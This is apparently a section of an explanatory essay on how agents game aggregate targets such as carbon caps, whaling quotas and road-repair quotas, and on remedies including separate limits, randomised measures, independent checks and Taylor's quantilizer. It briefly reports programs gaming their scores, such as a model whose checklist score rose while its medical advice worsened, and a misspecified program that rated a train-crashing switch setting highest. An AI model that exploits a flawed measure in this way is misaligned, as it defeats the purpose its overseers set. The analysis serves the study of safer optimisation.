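Suppose each component adds to the purpose at a constant rate, so that one unit earns *w* credits towards the target and adds *v* to the purpose. Each credit is then worth *v*/*w*, and the total passes the test if *v*/*w* is the same for every component. Carbon dioxide passes because each tonne counts once and does the same harm. The 100 km road target fails because a credit from a busy road is worth 10,000 car-km a day and one from a quiet road only 500.

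Whether an aggregate limit is suitable depends on its purpose. The blue whale unit suited a cartel that wanted to limit the supply of oil, since a unit of blue whale and a unit of fin whale gave about the same amount of oil. It did not suit conservation, because the two species could not sustain the loss of the same number of whales. California's carbon cap is likewise suitable for limiting climate change but not for controlling soot.

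A total that fails the test may still do little damage, because the agent also needs a reason to choose the less valuable units, usually that they are cheaper. In the example of the two plants, trading protected people's lungs when emissions were cheaper to cut at the plant in the crowded area. The RECLAIM results are consistent with no strong link in Los Angeles between the cost of cutting emissions and nearby residents' incomes.

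In the land cases, whatever makes a mountainside or a spare field cheap usually also makes it less useful for saving forest or growing grain, so an honest official with a tight budget can do as much harm as a cynical one.

### Separate limits and the freedom they leave

The most direct repair is to set a limit for each component, which stops the swaps, and it has some of the best evidence behind it. Limits by species let governments protect blue whales without closing the whole hunt, and training on the worst group made a bird classifier far more accurate for that group.

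Separate limits give up some of the savings that justified a limit on the total. In the example of the two plants, capping each at 70 tonnes costs 900 more than trading. A regulator can also get part of the protection at a lower cost than separate caps. If plant B had to cut at least 15 tonnes and the rest could be traded, the total cost would be 1,050, and exposure to soot would fall to 1.755 million, halfway between its levels under trading and under separate caps.

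RECLAIM had a partial limit of this kind. It divided the region into a coastal zone, where pollution problems tended to be worse, and an inland zone. Coastal plants could buy permits only from other coastal plants, while inland plants could buy from either zone. This prevented trading from moving pollution from inland to the coast, but trading could still move it from one coastal neighbourhood to another.

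A state advisory committee has proposed adding caps to California's carbon market for individual facilities in, near or upwind of disadvantaged communities. Each facility would have to cut its emissions at least as fast as the average. Resources for the Future's *How Would Facility-Specific Emissions Caps Affect the California Carbon Market* estimates that the state would have to lower the overall cap by about 2 million tons, or 0.72 per cent of the permits for 2024, and that the effect on the market would be small. This is a model forecast, but it suggests that separate limits can work without disrupting the market much if only some facilities need them.

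Splitting a total into separate limits also leaves each part more exposed to chance. Suppose each of 20 plants emits 100 tonnes a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10 tonnes, and their emissions vary independently. Their combined emissions average 2,000 tonnes, with a standard deviation of about 45 tonnes, or about 2 per cent. For each plant the figure is 10 per cent, so it has to aim much further below its limit to be equally sure of staying within it. A school has the same problem with the pass rate of a subgroup of five pupils.

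A regulator can add limits, but the agent keeps whatever freedom they leave. Suppose the ministry divides its roads into four classes: busy urban, busy rural, quiet urban and quiet rural. If it fixes only the total, at 100 km, the council can choose three of the four lengths, and the total determines the last. If the ministry also fixes the total length of busy roads, the council can choose two, and if it fixes the total length of urban roads as well, the council can still choose one.

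| Class of road | One allowed plan | Another allowed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Busy urban | 20 km | 5 km |
| Busy rural | 5 km | 20 km |
| Quiet urban | 20 km | 35 km |
| Quiet rural | 55 km | 40 km |

Both plans have 100 km of road in total, including 25 km of busy road and 40 km of urban road. If a busy urban road carries twice the traffic of a busy rural one, the second plan serves far fewer people but still meets every limit. This is possible because the limits fix the total for each category but not how the categories overlap, which is also why the classifier could accept only black men and white women.

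A fourth limit, on busy urban road, would determine all four lengths, but the council could still choose which busy urban roads to repair and how thickly to lay the asphalt. Each limit removes one way the agent can shift things, and real tasks have more ways than anyone can list. Ten yes-or-no features alone produce 1,024 classes to measure. Separate limits therefore work best when the regulator knows which few differences matter most and the agent gains little by exploiting the rest.

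### Better weights and more measures

If the regulator knows how much each component is worth, it can keep a single total and correct the weights. The agent can still choose its mix of components, but swaps between them now reflect their worth. This is cheaper than separate limits, but it requires more knowledge, and the weights have to be updated as the components' worth changes. A blue whale, for example, was worth far more to conservation in 1960 than in 1930.

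One set of weights can also serve only one purpose, so a regulator with two purposes needs two limits. Suppose the regulator decides that soot matters most and counts each tonne from plant B as 20 tonnes from plant A, because 20 times as many people live near B. It sets a weighted cap that allows the same exposure as equal cuts would. Cutting a tonne at B now earns 20 credits for 40 units of money, so B cuts 31.5 tonnes and A cuts nothing. Exposure falls to 1.47 million as planned, but the plants together emit 168.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide, well above the climate target of 140.

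Reweighting has a mixed record in practice. Giving rare examples more weight worked well for bird photographs but not for sentence pairs, and China's quality rules did not stop its new farmland from getting worse. Cross and colleagues showed that even an agent that counts everything people value can end at the worst of the efficient outcomes if it trades those things off at the wrong rates.

Regulators who cannot find one good formula can add measures instead. Manheim argues that even a crude measure of something neglected can be valuable, because the agent has already made the easy gains on what the target measures. Recording the hours schools spend on art, for example, would at least make it harder to abolish art lessons. Different measures also tend to require different behaviour, which makes them harder to game all at once.

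Reporting the parts of an average separately can correct a misleading comparison without any new data. Suppose 20 per cent of pupils in state A are rich and average 80 marks, while the other 80 per cent are poor and average 60. In state B, 80 per cent are rich and average 75, while the other 20 per cent are poor and average 55. B has the higher overall average, 71 against 64, although both rich and poor pupils do better in A. Manheim cites rankings of American states that reversed in this way when analysts compared subgroups.

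But a long list of measures may not prevent gaming. English hospitals had about 50 kinds of target and Soviet enterprises about 30, and managers in both systems still found things to neglect. A new measure helps only if it gets worse when the agent makes the harmful shift. A longer list also makes it harder for staff to know what their employer wants and, as Manheim notes, for the employer to predict how staff might game the measures.

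### Measures the agent cannot predict

An agent cannot aim at a measure it does not know. Manheim describes how an evaluator can use this by keeping the measure secret, choosing part of it after the work is finished, or drawing it at random.

Suppose the road ministry announces that in December it will toss a coin for each council to decide whether to judge it on length or on traffic. A council passes on length if it resurfaces 100 km, and on traffic if the new surfaces serve 250,000 car-km a day. A council that resurfaces only quiet roads saves 50 units of money compared with one that resurfaces a mix of quiet and busy roads, but it passes only on length, while the other passes on both. If the fine for failing is more than 100 units, the expected fine for resurfacing only quiet roads is more than 50, which exceeds the saving. The ministry has to count traffic in only about half the councils.

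It could count traffic in a tenth of them, but the fine would then have to exceed 500. Rare checks with heavy fines save money on measurement, but a council that made a small, honest mistake about its traffic would pay the same fine as one that ignored traffic altogether.

Randomness alone does not help if the rewards add up. If each item on a checklist has a weight drawn at random between 0 and 2, an agent that cares about its average score will treat every item as worth 1, as it would with fixed weights, and will still do the easy ones. Random checks work in the road example because they sometimes measure traffic, which the old target never did.

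Keeping a measure secret has other drawbacks. People who do not know the measure have to understand its purpose well enough to aim for it, or the reward will seem arbitrary. They can also infer the measure from who gets rewarded, so secrecy lasts longest if the evaluator changes the measure after each use, as examiners do when they write new questions each year. Even then, pupils who know the usual types of question have an advantage. Managers may also leak a measure if their own bonuses depend on the results.

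Choosing the measure afterwards lets evaluators drop any part that somebody has clearly gamed, but it also lets them favour friends. Manheim suggests leaving the choice to someone with no direct stake, or announcing a random procedure in advance. He supports this with reasoning and examples, not experiments. A ministry could gather better evidence by randomly assigning different measures to councils and comparing what happened to their roads.

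### Checking the purpose itself

An independent check measures whether the outcome improved without using the figure the agent was trying to reach. Such checks exposed the problem in several of the cases. English patients reported longer waits than the official figures showed. Younger pupils in Chicago improved on the test that carried penalties but not on one that carried none. Judged by clinicians' criteria, a model with a rising checklist score was giving worse advice.

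Such checks can be fairly small when the harm is common. If a hospital has harmed 5 per cent of its patients by delaying follow-ups, a reviewer who examines 60 patients at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If it has harmed one in 1,000, the reviewer needs to examine about 3,000 for the same chance, which makes random checks a poor defence against rare disasters.

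The check has to be independent in practice. Soviet whaling inspectors, who shared the crews' bonuses, let most violations pass, but large-scale illegal whaling stopped once foreign observers came aboard. Of these cases, this one gives the clearest evidence that a check changed what people did, although some false reporting continued.

A check also stops being independent if officials attach large rewards or penalties to it. Chicago's second test was informative because schools had no reason to prepare for it. If the city had also penalised schools for their results on that test, teachers would probably have drilled pupils for both.

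Some purposes are hard to check. To know whether a park saved any forest, researchers must estimate what farmers would have cleared without it. Federal officials required extensive evaluation of RECLAIM from the start. Yet according to Fowlie and colleagues, its effect on emissions was still controversial after 15 years because evaluators could not agree on what would have happened under the old rules. Independent checks are most useful where the outcome is visible within months and has few other causes.

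### Optimising less hard

The remaining repair keeps the measure but reduces the pressure to maximize it. Employers can weaken the incentive when the unmeasured work matters, or reward staff for reaching a standard rather than for getting the highest possible figure. Manheim expects salespeople who earn a bonus for reaching a set figure to be less likely to steal credit or alienate customers with aggressive tactics.

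However, a standard does not prevent redistribution. Most of the human cases in the table involved a fixed target or cap, and the problem was how agents reached it. People can also start to treat a limit as a goal, as Manheim says airlines did with a rule on the maximum hours that crews could work. Crews may have become more tired than before the rule.

Taylor made a more precise proposal for programs in 2016, the quantilizer, which chooses at random from the best fraction of a set of actions instead of always taking the best one. The set should contain actions that people already trust, such as those experienced staff normally take, with each weighted by how often it is taken in ordinary practice.

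Suppose a program scores 1,000 equally common past plans for road repairs, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Two of the plans would be ruinous, perhaps because they used a cheap surface that melts in summer. The score doesn't measure this flaw, and those two plans rank highest. The table shows what happens as the program chooses from a smaller and smaller fraction of top-scoring plans.

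| Plans it chooses from | Average score | Chance of a ruinous plan |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 0.2% |
| Best 100 | 95 | 2% |
| Best 10 | 99.5 | 20% |
| Best 2 | 99.9 | 100% |

Most of the gain comes from moving to the best tenth. Going from there to the best hundredth adds 4.5 points and makes disaster ten times as likely. In general, a quantilizer that chooses from the best fraction *q* is at most 1/*q* times as likely to take any given action as ordinary practice is. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times the ordinary level, regardless of what the score fails to measure.

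The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted set is. In Cross and colleagues' example of the two trains, the flawed program gives its highest score to the one switch setting out of four that makes them crash. If it treated all four settings as equally ordinary and chose at random from the best half, it would crash the trains half the time. If it instead drew on signallers' past decisions, one in 100,000 of which had caused a crash, choosing at random from the best tenth would cause a crash at most once in 10,000 decisions.

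Risk also builds up with repetition, so a program that accepts a 2 per cent chance of ruin in each decision has a 45 per cent chance of causing ruin at least once in 30 independent decisions. A quantilizer also cannot find a solution that nobody has used before, so developers who want better results will be tempted to shrink the fraction or widen the set.

Quantilizers are also better suited to rare disasters than to the problem in most of these cases. Suppose a third of the 1,000 past plans neglected busy roads, and these score highest because quiet roads are cheap and the score counts kilometres. The top-scoring tenth would then all neglect busy roads. The guarantee still holds, but it only limits neglect to ten times its earlier rate, which is no limit at all when that rate was already a third. Nobody appears to have tried a quantilizer on any of the targets in the table of cases.
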